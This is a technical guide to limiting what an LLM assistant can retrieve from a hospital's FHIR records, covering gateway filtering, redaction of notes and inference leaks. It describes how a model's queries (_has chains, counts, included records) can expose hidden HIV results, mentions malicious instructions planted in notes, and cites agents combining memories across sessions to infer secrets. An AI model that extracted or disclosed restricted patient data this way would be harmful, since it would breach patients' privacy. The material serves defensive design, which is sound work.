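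These models date from 2025, and current ones would very likely do better. A hospital can check a draft policy against every decision it already knows to be right. A program can replay 5,000 decisions in seconds and list every difference, and the model can then revise its rules until none remain. More and Sural suggest a similar division of work, in which a conventional algorithm finds correct rules, the model simplifies them, and a formal check or human review follows.

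Even a perfect match would not make the policy good, because mining reproduces the hospital's past practice. If clinicians could open any chart, the mined policy would let them keep doing so. Drafting from the written policy avoids this problem, but ordinary language is ambiguous. "Clinicians may see the records of patients they treat" does not specify whether a covering doctor counts as treating the patient, or for how long after a visit a doctor still does. A model may be most useful if it lists such questions for the privacy officer before it writes any code.

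### When attributes are worth the cost

NIST's cybersecurity centre has described ABAC adoption as slow despite its advantages, even though NIST had already published detailed guidance. A likely reason is the work involved, since someone has to define each attribute, keep its source accurate and deal with people who are wrongly denied access.

To decide whether a rule needs more than a role, a hospital can ask whether two people in the same job should ever have different access to the same kind of record. If every billing clerk may work on every claim, a role is enough. If only one of two cardiologists is treating a patient, they should have different access to her record, so the rule also needs an attribute for the care relationship.

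For each attribute rule, the hospital has to find a system that already records the fact the rule depends on, and estimate how often that record is wrong. If clinicians open 20,000 charts a month through the assistant and the appointment data misses 3% of real care relationships, a rule based on that data will wrongly refuse 600 requests a month. That may be acceptable if the rule limits a cardiologist to a few thousand charts instead of 300,000, especially if adding the on-call rota removes most of the errors. A condition on working hours is harder to justify, because it would refuse nurses whenever a handover runs late and would add little protection once the rule checks the care relationship. A purpose condition is easier to add, because the hospital sets the purpose once for each application, and it becomes necessary as soon as a training job and a bedside assistant use the same API.

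## Filtering queries and structured results

The gateway has to apply the access rules to each query and to whatever the server returns. Google released an open-source gateway for this purpose in June 2022. Google's *Secure FHIR Data Access Design Doc* proposes four methods: confining a query to one patient, allowing only listed queries, rewriting the query, and removing data from the response. Google designed the gateway mainly for community health workers who collect data on phones, but it can run in front of any FHIR server. The design also allows for an application that misbehaves, so it suits an assistant whose queries come from a language model.

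The gateway's core verifies the access token and parses the query. A plugin, which the hospital's programmers can write, then decides whether to grant access. The queries below omit the code system address that comes before each medical code in a real query.

### Confining a query to one patient

```
Before:  GET /Observation?code=2160-0
After:   GET /Observation?patient=4471&code=2160-0
```

The gateway refuses the first query, which requests every patient's creatinine results, so the assistant has to specify a patient. The gateway identifies the patient in a query using FHIR's "patient compartment", a published definition of which record types belong to a patient and which fields link them. The plugin then decides whether this user may see this patient. Google expects most access rules to reduce to that decision.

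The check takes little compute because the gateway usually doesn't have to open any records. But it slows questions about several patients, since the assistant may need 14 queries to look up the potassium of everyone in the cardiologist's clinic.

Checking which patient a request names doesn't limit what the request returns from that patient's chart. For example, `GET /Patient/4471/$everything` names a single patient and returns her whole record. The check also fails for `GET /Observation/88213`, which requests a result by its ID and names no patient. The gateway has to fetch that record to determine whose it is.

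### Allowing only listed queries

```
Template:  GET /Observation?patient={patient}&code=2160-0&date=ge{date}
Before:    GET /Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory
After:     GET /Observation?patient=4471&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-09-01
```

The gateway rejects the "before" query, which would return all 1,240 laboratory results, and accepts the second because it fits the template. Google proposes templates mainly for queries that don't concern a particular patient, but a hospital could require one for every query. The drawback is that someone has to write a template for each kind of question and update it when the work changes.

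A template check has to cover every parameter, or the assistant could add one that widens the search. HL7 lets a program put the parameters in the web address (a GET request) or in the body of the message (a POST request), so a gateway that checks only the address would miss parameters in the body.

Google's *Concepts* explains that queries on Google's own allowed list bypass the access checker, the plugin that decides whether the user may see the patient. If a hospital added the creatinine template to this list to restrict its assistant, the assistant could read any patient's creatinine. The hospital should put the template in the plugin instead, so that the patient check still applies.

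### Rewriting the query

```
Before:  GET /Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory
After:   GET /Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory&code:not=59419-2
```

Here the gateway adds a condition that uses the code from Google's example to exclude HIV viral loads. FHIR joins separate search parameters with "and", so an added condition can only narrow the set of matches. The server leaves the viral load out of its response, so the gateway never receives it. The method adds little delay, but programmers have to write suitable conditions for each record type.

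The condition above excludes only one code. Laboratories also report viral loads under other codes, such as 20447-9, and some use their own codes. Google suggests referring to a maintained set of codes when there are many to protect. Query rewriting also doesn't work for `GET /Observation/88213`, which has no search conditions to change.

A server may also ignore the added condition, because HL7 advises servers to ignore parameters they don't support. Suppose the gateway narrows `GET /Patient` to `GET /Patient?general-practitioner=812`. A server that doesn't support this parameter may return every patient in the hospital. The gateway can detect this by checking the response's "self" link, where the server must list the parameters it used. If the added condition is missing from the link, the gateway should discard the response.

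The self link can leak information because it would show the assistant `code:not=59419-2`. This is harmless if the gateway adds the condition to all of the clerk's laboratory searches. If the gateway adds it only for patients who have a viral load on file, the link reveals which patients have one.

### Removing data from the response

```
Query:   GET /Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory
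Before:  1,240 results, including the viral load
After:   1,239 results
```

With response filtering, the gateway sends the query unchanged and checks the records that come back. This lets it handle a request for a specific record, such as `Observation/88213`, and catch records that query rewriting missed. It requires the most processing of any method because the gateway has to open and check every record. It also can't remove information that someone could infer from the response but that doesn't appear in it.

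The first release of Google's gateway could limit queries to specific patients and included the allowed list. It also let plugins process responses, but it could not rewrite queries. According to Google's *Releases*, version 0.2.0 let plugins change requests and version 0.4.0 let them remove query parameters. A hospital can now build all four methods on this software, but the hospital has to supply the rules. The two sample plugins determine which patients a user may see, and neither contains a rule about HIV results.

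### How a search can reveal a result without returning it

Suppose the gateway removes every viral load from the clerk's responses, and his assistant sends this query, adapted from Google's design document:

```
GET /Patient?_id=4471&_has:Observation:patient:code-value-quantity=59419-2$gt1000
```

A query can use the `_has` parameter to return patient 4471's record only if she has an HIV viral load above 1,000. The parameter performs a reverse chained search, which selects records by the properties of other records that refer to them. The query names one patient and requests a Patient record, which a billing clerk may normally read. If the server returns her record, the clerk learns that she has HIV. The response contains only details such as her name and date of birth, so there is no viral load for the gateway to remove.

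The assistant could also work out her highest result by repeating the query with different thresholds. Each query could halve the possible range, so 20 queries would be enough to find the result among a million possible values.

This can happen without an attack. If the clerk asks whether the patient has HIV and a direct search returns nothing, a model proficient in FHIR might try this query next.

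Rewriting is difficult here because the gateway would have to understand the whole query to know which condition to add. Google gives this reason for disabling chaining in the first release. Forward chained searches, which follow a link from one record to another, create the same problem. For example, `GET /Encounter?patient=4471&diagnosis:Condition.code=B20` returns only the visits linked to a diagnosis of HIV disease.

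Listing the search parameters each user's assistant may send and refusing the rest is safer than rejecting only those that begin with `_has`. HL7 also allows `_has` inside a forward chain, as in `patient._has:...`. The `_filter` parameter can express chains in its own syntax, and `_content` searches all the text in a record. Even an ordinary parameter leaks data if it tests a field that the gateway hides. A match for `GET /Patient?_id=4471&address-city=Boston` confirms that the patient lives in Boston even if the gateway masks her address.

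Giving up chained searches is a fairly small loss. Programs often use them to save a step, for example by finding a patient's visits directly from her medical record number. Without chaining, the assistant has to look up the patient first and then search for her visits.

### Linked records, counts and result pages

A client can also ask the server to attach related records to search results. `GET /Patient?_id=4471&_revinclude=Observation:patient` returns the patient's demographic record and every Observation that refers to her, including all 1,240 laboratory results. A gateway that checks only the record type at the start of the query would treat this as a request for demographics. Conditions added to the main search don't filter the attached records, because the server applies those conditions first. HL7 warns that broad, repeated inclusions might retrieve a patient's full record "or even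 more than that".

Some inclusions, such as adding the prescriber to a prescription, are useful and low-risk. The gateway can allow a short list of these, but it should still check every record in the response because a server may attach related records that nobody requested.

Counts reveal information even when the server returns no records. The server returns only a total in response to `GET /Observation?patient=4471&code=59419-2&_summary=count`. If the total is 1, the patient has had the test. Setting `_count=0` has the same effect.

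Ordinary searches can also return a total. If the gateway removes a viral load result after the server has counted the matches, the assistant may receive 1,239 results with a total of 1,240. Google Cloud's *Implementing pagination and search totals with FHIR search* explains that the search total is an estimate until the last page of results, where it is exact. A mismatch on that page would be good evidence of a hidden record. The total is optional in FHIR, so the gateway can delete it.

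Servers return long lists of results in pages. On HAPI, a widely used open-source FHIR server, the link to the next page contains a random identifier but doesn't identify the patient. Google lets these links through without a patient check and considers the risk probably acceptable, because the identifiers are random and short-lived. But someone who found a recent link in a log might be able to open another patient's results. A gateway can prevent this by replacing each link with a signed one that identifies the user and the patient.

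Paginated results can also reveal where a hidden record was. If the assistant requests results one per page in date order and the gateway removes the viral load, that page will be empty. The results on the pages before and after it give the viral load's approximate date.

Rewriting searches avoids most of these problems with counts and pages, because the server excludes hidden records before it counts the results or divides them into pages. The gateway should therefore rewrite searches wherever possible and then check the response for linked records and missed codes.

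### Security labels

Long lists of medical codes are awkward to include in every query. Instead, the hospital can mark sensitive records with security labels and have the gateway filter on those. A label is a code in the record's metadata:

```
"meta": {
  "security": [{ "code": "R" }, { "code": "HIV" }]
}
```

`R` means "restricted" and is one of a ranked series of confidentiality levels, so someone cleared for restricted records can also read normal ones. `HIV` describes the kind of sensitivity and has no rank. The gateway can add `_security:not=HIV` to a search to exclude every record with that label, whatever its medical code. In *FHIR native fine-grained access control*, Rostislav Antonov, an engineer at Health Samurai, describes a similar design for the company's Aidbox server. The server compares each user's labels with those on the records and rewrites queries so that the database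 returns only matches.

The method depends on someone labelling records correctly. According to HL7's *Security Labels*, the author of a record generally assigns its confidentiality code, and others can change it later. Clinicians are unlikely to label records reliably by hand, so most hospitals will need software that assigns labels from lists of codes. The lists have to cover antiretroviral prescriptions, HIV diagnoses and related claims as well as laboratory tests.

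Many records will have no confidentiality label. HL7's 2026 draft for the next release of FHIR clarifies that the label is optional. HL7 notes that when it is missing, a record's content may imply how confidential the record is. Its examples are a report with an HIV test, which is always highly confidential, and a routine electrolytes report, which rarely is. A gateway can make that distinction only if someone has given it a list of codes.

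Suppose the hospital began labelling results in January 2025, and 900 of the patient's 1,240 results are older. If the gateway releases unlabelled results and the viral load is among those 900, the label rule won't protect it. If the gateway withholds unlabelled results, the cardiologist loses most of the patient's history, including the older creatinine results she needs for comparison. Antonov notes that old data may need relabelling, and the hospital should do that before launch. Until the old results are labelled, the hospital can release them to treating clinicians, and to other permitted users only when the test is on a list of routine tests.

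Labels can reveal the information they protect. A search for `_security=HIV` shows whether the patient has such records, so the gateway should refuse it from anyone who isn't allowed to see them. The response as a whole can also carry a label, which matches its most confidential record. If the gateway removes the viral load but leaves that label unchanged, the assistant receives 1,239 routine results marked "restricted", which suggests that a confidential record was removed.

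### Masking a single field

Sometimes only part of a record is sensitive. A patient who has moved to a women's shelter may want to hide her home address, while the clerk still needs her billing address. Both are in the same Patient record. Health Samurai's *FHIR native fine-grained access control* describes how a flag on the record tells the server to check its fields one by one. The server replaces each forbidden value with a standard marker:

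```
"address": [
  { "use": "billing", "city": "Boston" },
  { "extension": [{ "url": "data-absent-reason", "valueCode": "masked" }] }
]
```

(The real marker gives a full web address in place of `data-absent-reason`.)

Masking has several drawbacks. Antonov reports that checking individual fields measurably slows the server and that masking a required field can break strict FHIR conformance. The marker also shows that a hidden value exists. That may be acceptable for an address, since nearly everyone has one, but not for a viral load, because the name of the test would remain visible even with the number masked. The gateway should remove the viral load record entirely.

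FHIR records can also contain a readable summary that repeats the contents of other fields. If the gateway masks the address field but leaves the summary, the model can read the address there. The simplest solution is to delete the summary from any record with a masked field.

### When missing records look like an absence

Suppose the patient has asked the hospital to restrict her HIV records, and the gateway withholds the antiretroviral from the cardiologist. The cardiologist wants to prescribe simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and asks the assistant whether it interacts with anything the patient takes. The server returns six unrestricted prescriptions. The model checks them correctly and reports that it found no interactions. But the withheld antiretroviral may interact with simvastatin and cause severe muscle damage.

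HL7's standard permits a server to return "200 OK", the code for a successful request, even when it has left out some results. An empty list may mean that no data exists or that the user is not allowed to see it, and HL7 describes the two cases as "indistinguishable". A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the response contains no sign that anything is missing.

The gateway can add a warning to the response instead. HL7 has a code for this, `suppressed`, which means that some information "was not or might not have been returned" because of privacy rules or access permissions, among other reasons. The warning travels as an extra entry in the list of results:

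```
{
  "search": { "mode": "outcome" },
  "resource": {
    "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
    "issue": [{
      "severity": "warning",
      "code": "suppressed",
      "diagnostics": "The gateway withheld some prescriptions."
    }]
  }
}
```

Some systems already send warnings like this for other reasons. InteliChart, a health software company, documents an API that returns HTTP status 200 with a warning that it left out additional results because they lacked a required code.

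The warning helps only if the assistant acts on it. HL7 UK's *Exception Handling*, a draft guide, requires applications to check search results for such entries. An assistant that converts the prescriptions to plain text for the model could easily drop the warning. Its code should therefore check for the warning and, if it is there, display a fixed sentence beside the answer, so that the cardiologist sees it whatever the model writes.

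However, a warning can reveal that hidden data exists, just as a badly worded refusal can. The gateway can reduce this leak by attaching the same notice to every response the clerk gets. HL7's wording allows this, since it covers information that "might not" have been returned. But clinicians would soon stop reading a notice that appears on every chart, so the gateway should warn them only when it has withheld something.

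The right choice depends on what the gateway is hiding and who is asking.

| Withheld data | Who is asking | What the gateway should return |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratory results | Billing clerk | A refusal that states the limit of his role |
| Prescriptions or allergies | Treating clinician | A specific warning, with a link to the override |
| HIV or psychiatric results | Treating clinician | A general warning on the whole chart |
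| Claims for sensitive care | Billing clerk | The same notice for every patient |
| Addiction-clinic records without consent | Anyone outside the clinic | The same notice for every patient |

Prescriptions and allergies are the most dangerous records to withhold from clinicians, so they justify the most explicit warning. For HIV and psychiatric results, the warning should depend on the chart, not the query. Otherwise, the cardiologist's assistant could find out what the gateway withholds by searching for one test at a time. Addiction-clinic records need the most discretion, because confirming that someone attends such a clinic is itself a disclosure.

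HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* describes another option for medicines, in which decision-support software with access to the hidden prescription can check for interactions and advise the clinician to use the emergency override if it finds one. In the simvastatin example, the cardiologist would learn that the drug may interact with a restricted medicine and could then open the record. A dermatologist prescribing a skin cream would see no alert. This discloses less than a warning on every prescription list, but the hospital must run the interaction check behind the gateway, on the complete list of medicines.

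When an assistant requests a record by its ID, the gateway can also reveal which records exist if it returns "403 Forbidden" for a hidden record and "404 Not Found" for one that doesn't exist. In *Data Leakage and US Core Error Guidance*, a discussion among FHIR developers, one participant warns that an error code could disclose a laboratory result about HIV in this way. The gateway should return 404 in both cases for users who should not know that a record exists.

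### Free-form queries or fixed functions

Many of these leaks arise because the model can write any query it likes. The hospital could instead offer it a few functions with fixed queries behind them:

```
kidney_results(patient, since)
current_medicines(patient)
claim_and_reply(claim_number)
```

The model can't add `_has`, attach linked records or request a count, because the functions have no parameters for these options. Similarly, the models in *Prompts Don't Protect* could not choose a tool missing from their list. Fixed functions are also easier to test, because three functions produce far fewer kinds of query than the full FHIR search language.

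Fixed functions can also make answers more reliable. A model asked about allergies might send `GET /AllergyIntolerance?patient=4471&clinical-status=active`, which misses any allergy whose status nobody recorded. HL7 calls that "probably unsafe" and shows a second query that finds the missing records. A programmer can build both queries into a fixed function once, whereas a model writing free-form queries has to generate both every time.

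The drawback is that the assistant can't answer questions nobody planned for. If the cardiologist asks how the patient's potassium changed after a course of antibiotics, none of the three functions will help. She may open the chart herself, which takes longer but is safe, or paste parts of it into another tool that the gateway doesn't control.

A broader function can recover much of the lost usefulness. For example, `lab_trend(patient, test, since)` could accept any of 200 approved tests, with a separate list for each role. The assistant could then answer the potassium question, and each call would still return only one kind of result. The hospital can also record the questions the assistant fails to answer during a pilot and add functions for the common ones.

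The gateway has to enforce these limits too, because a function in the assistant's code restricts the model but doesn't stop a faulty assistant from using its token to send other queries. The gateway can reject any query that doesn't match one of the functions' templates. Alternatively, the FHIR server can define named queries, which programs call with `_query` followed by the name. A server must refuse names it doesn't recognise, but HL7 recommends that it accept standard search parameters alongside a named query, so the gateway still has to reject any extra parameters.

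Health Samurai's *Release Notes* announced in June 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and similar applications could connect directly to its Aidbox server through MCP. Before enabling a ready-made connection like this, a hospital should check which functions the model can call. A `search` function that accepts any FHIR query gives the model as much freedom as writing the query itself.

Fixed functions are clearly the better choice for the billing clerk, because his questions are predictable and he has no need to search clinical data freely. The choice is less clear for the cardiologist, whose questions vary more and who is already allowed to read most of the chart. Her assistant could write its own queries in a restricted grammar that allows one patient, an approved record type, and conditions on code and date only. A program can check those limits exactly, and she could still ask about any laboratory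 test she is entitled to see.

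## Free-text notes: what redaction catches and misses

A clinical note has few typed fields for the gateway to filter. Suppose the insurer wants to know why the cardiologist ordered the echocardiogram, so the hospital lets the clerk's assistant fetch her October note. The gateway has already removed the HIV viral load from the patient's results, but the note reads: "HIV well controlled on darunavir/cobicistat, so avoid simvastatin. New murmur, breathless on stairs, echo requested." Cardiology notes are a permitted type, and a rule based on record type can only release or withhold the entire note.

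The clerk needs the second sentence. The cardiologist needs both.

### Removing identifiers and removing sensitive content

People use "redaction" for two tasks. De-identification removes information that identifies the patient. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method lists 18 categories of identifier, including names, dates and record numbers, but not diagnoses. Content redaction removes sensitive details, such as an HIV diagnosis or addiction treatment, and can leave the patient's name in place. Notes contain many such details. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* mentions family circumstances and patients' sex lives as well as treatment.

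| Who receives the note | Identifiers | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Treating cardiologist | Keep | Keep, unless a consent rule forbids it |
| Billing clerk | Keep, to match the note to the claim | Remove, unless the claim concerns it |
| Job that trains a model | Remove | Usually keep, because the model has to learn from it |

De-identification doesn't protect the patient's privacy in the clerk's case. He asked about patient 4471, so he knows whose note it is even if the gateway removes her name.

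Neupane and colleagues do not separate the two tasks. Their example turns "John Smith, 55, diagnosed with NSCLC in 2022" (a lung cancer) into "[PatientName], [Age], diagnosed with [Condition] in [Year]", which would be useless to the doctor treating him. The hospital summaries they started from redact too little. The printed sample has dashes for the name and date of birth, but still shows that the patient has HIV and takes HAART, a combination of antiretrovirals.

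### How software finds what to remove

Patterns match text with a fixed shape, such as the three, two and four digits of a US Social Security number. They are fast and predictable, but they don't work well for surnames, which have no fixed shape. A classifier learns from notes that people have marked up, then labels each word as a name, place, date or none of these. Many classifiers build on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that labels text but doesn't write it.

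A large language model can redact notes by following written instructions, without needing marked-up notes. It can either rewrite the note with the identifiers masked or list the passages to remove. The list is safer because ordinary code then makes the deletions, so the model cannot alter the rest of the note. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a tool that looks up each listed passage in the note and ignores any that the model invented or reworded. If one of its detectors fails, the tool returns nothing, so a crash cannot release a partly redacted note.

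Redacting notes before they reach the model keeps the removed text from both the model and any company that hosts it, but it can also remove information required for the task. In *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases of Social Determinants*, GPT-4 found fewer cases of unstable housing in de-identified notes than in the originals. The cardiologist's assistant would have a similar problem if redaction removed the date she raised the diuretic dose.

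Redacting the model's output hides patient data only from the person who reads the answer. It also has to catch paraphrases, since a model may turn "on HAART" into "takes daily medication for a chronic viral infection". Neupane and colleagues redact both before and after the model. Their second pass follows the obligations attached to the access decision, which can call for masking everything, removing only demographic details, or replacing diagnosis codes with broader categories.

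In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) use a tool much like the clerk's to check the finished report. They report that it removed all 280 identifiers found in reports on synthetic claims. That count would not include any identifiers that were missed.

### Checking the figures for a combined system

Neupane and colleagues tested their redaction on 500 notes containing 2,350 identifiers. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and a language model had filled the blanks with invented details. The fourth column below is calculated from their recall, and the last is their own count of the identifiers that remained.

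| Method | Precision | Recall | Misses implied by recall | Listed as remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 98.2% | 67.3% | 768 | 32 |
| BERT only | 92.1% | 89.8% | 240 | 24 |
| Both | 99.4% | 97.6% | 56 | 3 |

The last two columns should match, but they differ by a factor of 10 to 24, and the paper doesn't explain why. A second pass might account for some of the difference, but the same patterns would mostly miss the same identifiers again. Until someone resolves this, a hospital should plan on 56.

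These notes averaged 4.7 identifiers each. If misses are independent, the chance that a note still contains at least one identifier after redaction is 1 − 0.976^4.7, or about 11%. If only three identifiers remained across all the notes, at most 0.6% of the notes would be affected.

The average itself looks low. Burkin also refilled the blanks in MIMIC-IV discharge summaries and counted about 59 identifiers in each. At that density, the same 97.6% recall would leave at least one identifier in roughly three quarters of the summaries if misses were independent. The true share would probably be lower because misses tend to cluster. Software that fails to recognise a surname, for example, may miss it every time it appears.

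The access rules in the same system have smaller inconsistencies. The example rule, written as a formula, lets a cardiologist read records with a sensitivity of 2 or lower between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The version in the policy file has no sensitivity test and covers cardiac data instead, so the two would release different records. The decision point's reported accuracy of 99.1% on 200 simulated requests is also impossible, because it would mean 198.2 correct decisions.

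The system also keeps a risk score for each session, to stop someone from assembling a chart a piece at a time. It gives each item a sensitivity from 1 to 5, adds these up, and multiplies the total by the number of items read. The session ends if the score passes 20 for a cardiologist or 10 for a billing clerk. This worked every time in the tests, but the thresholds make little sense. Six creatinine results at the lowest sensitivity score 36, so the cardiologist's session would end before she read them all. Yet the clerk could read an HIV diagnosis, which has the highest sensitivity, because a single such item scores only 5. A limit on sensitivity for each role, with a separate and much higher limit on volume, would avoid both problems.

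Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger evaluation, reported in *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026). They made 107,800 runs on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, varying the permissions and switching off parts of the system in some runs. They measured how much patient data the system exposed, what redaction left behind, and whether the output was still useful. They report that the layers together substantially reduced exposure, kept the output useful for authorised roles and held up against prompt injection. The abstract gives no rates, so we can't use it to resolve the question of the 56 missed identifiers or to tell how much of the benefit came from redaction and how much from the access rules.

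### How well language models find identifiers

Two 2026 studies compare the methods on notes with independent answer keys. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues) used 100 real notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, with 5,322 marked identifiers. Burkin used intensive-care nursing notes in which realistic substitutes had replaced the real identifiers. The table gives recall, then precision.

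| Method | Children's cancer notes | Nursing notes |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 57.4% / 96.4% | 25.7% / 87.1% |
| Trained classifier | 80.1% / 69.4% | 87.0% / 58.3% |
| Language model | 96.0% / 88.3% | 95.6% / 87.6% |
| All three together | Not tested | 98.7% / 56.2% |

The language model in the first column is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the one in the second is Google's Gemma 4. Gemma is small enough to run on one graphics card inside the hospital, so notes don't have to go to an outside company to be redacted. Adding the classifier caught most of the place names that Gemma alone had missed, but more than two in five removals were then mistakes.

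Even the best of these methods missed some identifiers. Claude missed 211 in a typical run, about two per note. On discharge summaries, Burkin's most thorough combination found 95.3% and missed nearly three per summary. Almost all of those misses were names that his software had inserted into blanks it couldn't classify, so the result on real text might be better.

Many of the identifiers Claude missed were local, such as "TCH" for a hospital or four digits for a doctor's pager. A model is unlikely to recognize these from the HIPAA categories alone. When Palacios and colleagues named these kinds of identifiers in the prompt, Claude's misses of institutional identifiers fell from 61 to 13. Precision also fell, from 88.1% to 80.7%, and adding examples of text to leave alone recovered only part of the loss. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so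 another hospital should expect a smaller gain and will need its own list.

The answer key was incomplete too. The models had removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. Experts reviewed 49 of these and found that all were genuine identifiers. After the researchers added 227 missing identifiers to the key for ten notes, the basic prompt's recall on those notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%. A hospital that tests redaction against its own staff's markings may also overestimate recall, because staff stop noticing the abbreviations they use every day.

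Asking the model to check its own work can make redaction worse. When Gemma reviewed its own findings, it discarded so many true identifiers that recall fell to 71.1%. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 setups that used several calls or several models, and none had a better F1 than one call with a good prompt.

Results also vary with language, prompt and model. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026), GPT-4o missed 310 of 879 marked items and wrongly masked 4,848 passages, while a small DeepSeek model missed 576 items. These are older models, but a vendor's figure from English notes would have been of very little use to a Dutch hospital. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* found 95.0% recall for Microsoft's commercial service at a single centre.

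A hospital should ask vendors how many notes their tool fully redacted, since one surviving name is enough to identify a patient. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports a whole-note score of 93.3% for Mistral 7B on emergency notes. Four notes still contained a name, one of them a patient's.

### Finding sensitive topics

None of these figures shows whether software can find the HIV diagnosis in the cardiologist's note. The simplest method is to search for terms on a list. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques*, searched children's and young adults' notes for exact matches to 781 sensitive terms. This method misses any abbreviation that isn't on the list and treats "HIV test negative" like a diagnosis.

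Other details in a note can also reveal a diagnosis. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) uses a reference table of the codes, medications and symptoms associated with each sensitive diagnosis. A language model searches a patient's notes for these diagnoses and must copy its evidence word for word, so that software can check that the passages exist. A redaction tool could use the same approach. To hide an HIV diagnosis, it would have to remove "darunavir/cobicistat" as well as "HIV", and a pharmacist might still guess the diagnosis from "so avoid simvastatin".

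Models are fairly good at recognising that a whole document is sensitive. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) had six models label 105 synthetic clinic documents, and they recognised nearly all the ones about mental health, substance use, HIV or reproductive care. The test was easy because the models were given each document's type, which usually determined the answer. A cardiology note that briefly mentions HIV would be harder to recognise as sensitive.

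The models were much worse at listing which roles should see each document. They matched the human policy on 23% to 80% of documents, depending on the model. When a deterministic gate enforced the models' labels, it released 9 to 64 documents to people the policy excluded and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 requests it should have allowed. Labelling the same documents again changed up to 124 decisions. A hospital can therefore let a model propose the label "HIV", but people should decide which roles may read records with that label.

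### Withholding, redacting or extracting

Withholding whole note types is the easiest method to enforce, and many record systems already support something similar. *Organizational Perspectives on Technical Capabilities and Barriers Related to Pediatric Data Sharing* surveyed 13 organisations about what they could hold back from online patient accounts. Twelve could create a sensitive note type, but only six could separate out sensitive problems, and only two could separate out sensitive medications. The method fails when a sensitive diagnosis appears in an ordinary note, as it does in the cardiologist's. It can also hide a medicine that no other record mentions, like the methadone in the addiction clinic's note.

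Redaction keeps more of the note, but it misses some of what it should remove, and its mistakes can damage the text. General-purpose name finders, for example, label drugs and diagnoses as names. A wrongly deleted drug is a nuisance in a research dataset, but in the cardiologist's answer it means a medication is missing. The gateway should therefore put a visible marker wherever it deletes text.

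The third choice is to have a separate component read the full note behind the gateway and return only a short extract. The obvious version is a language model instructed to answer according to the user's role. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Candour*, using clinical records and three roles (administrative, support and medical staff). They argue that filtering whole passages fails because one passage often mixes permitted and restricted facts.

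With instructions alone, between 45% and 58% of answers leaked at least one fact that the user should not have received. Training the models to avoid leaks reduced this to between 10% and 38%. A third of the test cases involved medical staff, who may see everything, so the rates for the other two roles must be about 1.5 times as high as these averages. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the researchers report that prompting stronger ones did not close the gap.

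An extract leaks much less if the component can't write freely. For the clerk's appeal, it could fill in a form:

```
{ "test": "echocardiogram",
  "ordered": "2026-10-06",
  "reasons": ["new murmur", "breathlessness"] }
```

The gateway accepts only a valid date and entries from approved lists of tests and reasons. "HIV" is not on either list, so the component cannot send it, even if the note contains malicious instructions to do so. The component can still choose the wrong reason or overlook the right one, so it should also record which sentence it relied on, and the gateway should keep that sentence for a clinician to check before the appeal goes out. Like the fixed query functions, the form covers only questions planned in advance. If the insurer insists on the note itself, a trained staff member should read and redact it first, which is manageable for one note per appeal.

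The cardiologist's assistant doesn't need redacted notes. She is allowed to read the October note in the EHR, so the gateway can pass it whole. It can withhold only the notes that a consent rule covers, with the same warnings that other withheld records require. Redacting her notes would add a risk to the patient and do little to protect privacy.

De-identification is the right tool for model training, but the redacted notes are still patient data. If redaction missed two identifiers per note, a set of 100,000 notes would still contain about 200,000 identifiers. The hospital should keep the redacted set under the same access controls and contracts as the originals, unless an expert has found the remaining risk to be very small.

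## What the gateway cannot control once the model has the data

Filtering and redaction happen before data reaches the model. The gateway controls which records enter the model's context, but it does not by itself control what the model infers from them, which later answers repeat them, where the assistant stores them or who receives them. Patient 4471's HIV diagnosis can still reach someone who should not have it, even if every query passes every rule.

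Most remedies belong in the assistant or the network around it, but the gateway can help by limiting what one user or session can gather.

### A medication list that reveals a withheld diagnosis

Suppose the patient has asked the hospital to restrict access to her HIV diagnosis and viral load. The hospital agrees but leaves her prescriptions visible to clinicians because of the risk of drug interactions. The cardiologist asks the assistant to draft a referral to a cardiac rehabilitation programme. The gateway returns a medication list that includes darunavir/cobicistat, which doctors prescribe almost exclusively for HIV, and the model begins the letter with "This patient with HIV".

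The cardiologist could have worked this out herself, but the model has put it in a letter to people who might not have recognised the drug. Such an inference can also be wrong. Another antiretroviral combination, tenofovir/emtricitabine, is used both to treat HIV and to prevent it, so a model that takes it as proof of infection could give a patient a false diagnosis.

The gateway can hide the drug from staff who don't need to know about it, but the cardiologist does, so the hospital has to control what the assistant writes for her. The assistant's code can search each draft letter for terms that reveal the restricted diagnosis and ask her to confirm them before the letter goes out.

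An instruction in the prompt may also help. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulates conversations between a support agent with a memory and users whose personal details come from US census data. A short instruction not to state or presuppose such details reduced leakage to about the level of an agent without memory, with little loss of answer quality. Anonymising the text did not achieve this. The details concerned the agent's own users, so the result may not apply to patients' diagnoses.

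### Permitted answers that add up

A billing clerk is allowed to see the dates of patient 4471's appointments and the claims for them, with the names of sensitive clinics masked. One week he asks the assistant when her next hospital appointment is. The next week he asks about one of her claims, and the answer includes an internal programme code. Later, while working on another patient's bill, he asks what that code means, and the staff directory shows that it belongs to the addiction clinic. If the assistant remembers all three answers, it can combine them and tell him that patient 4471 attends the addiction clinic.

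*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests for this with similar clues, including an appointment date, a booking code and a public directory entry that explains the code. The researchers ran six memory systems with the same answering model, and in all six the agent combined facts from separate sessions to infer something the user had never stated.

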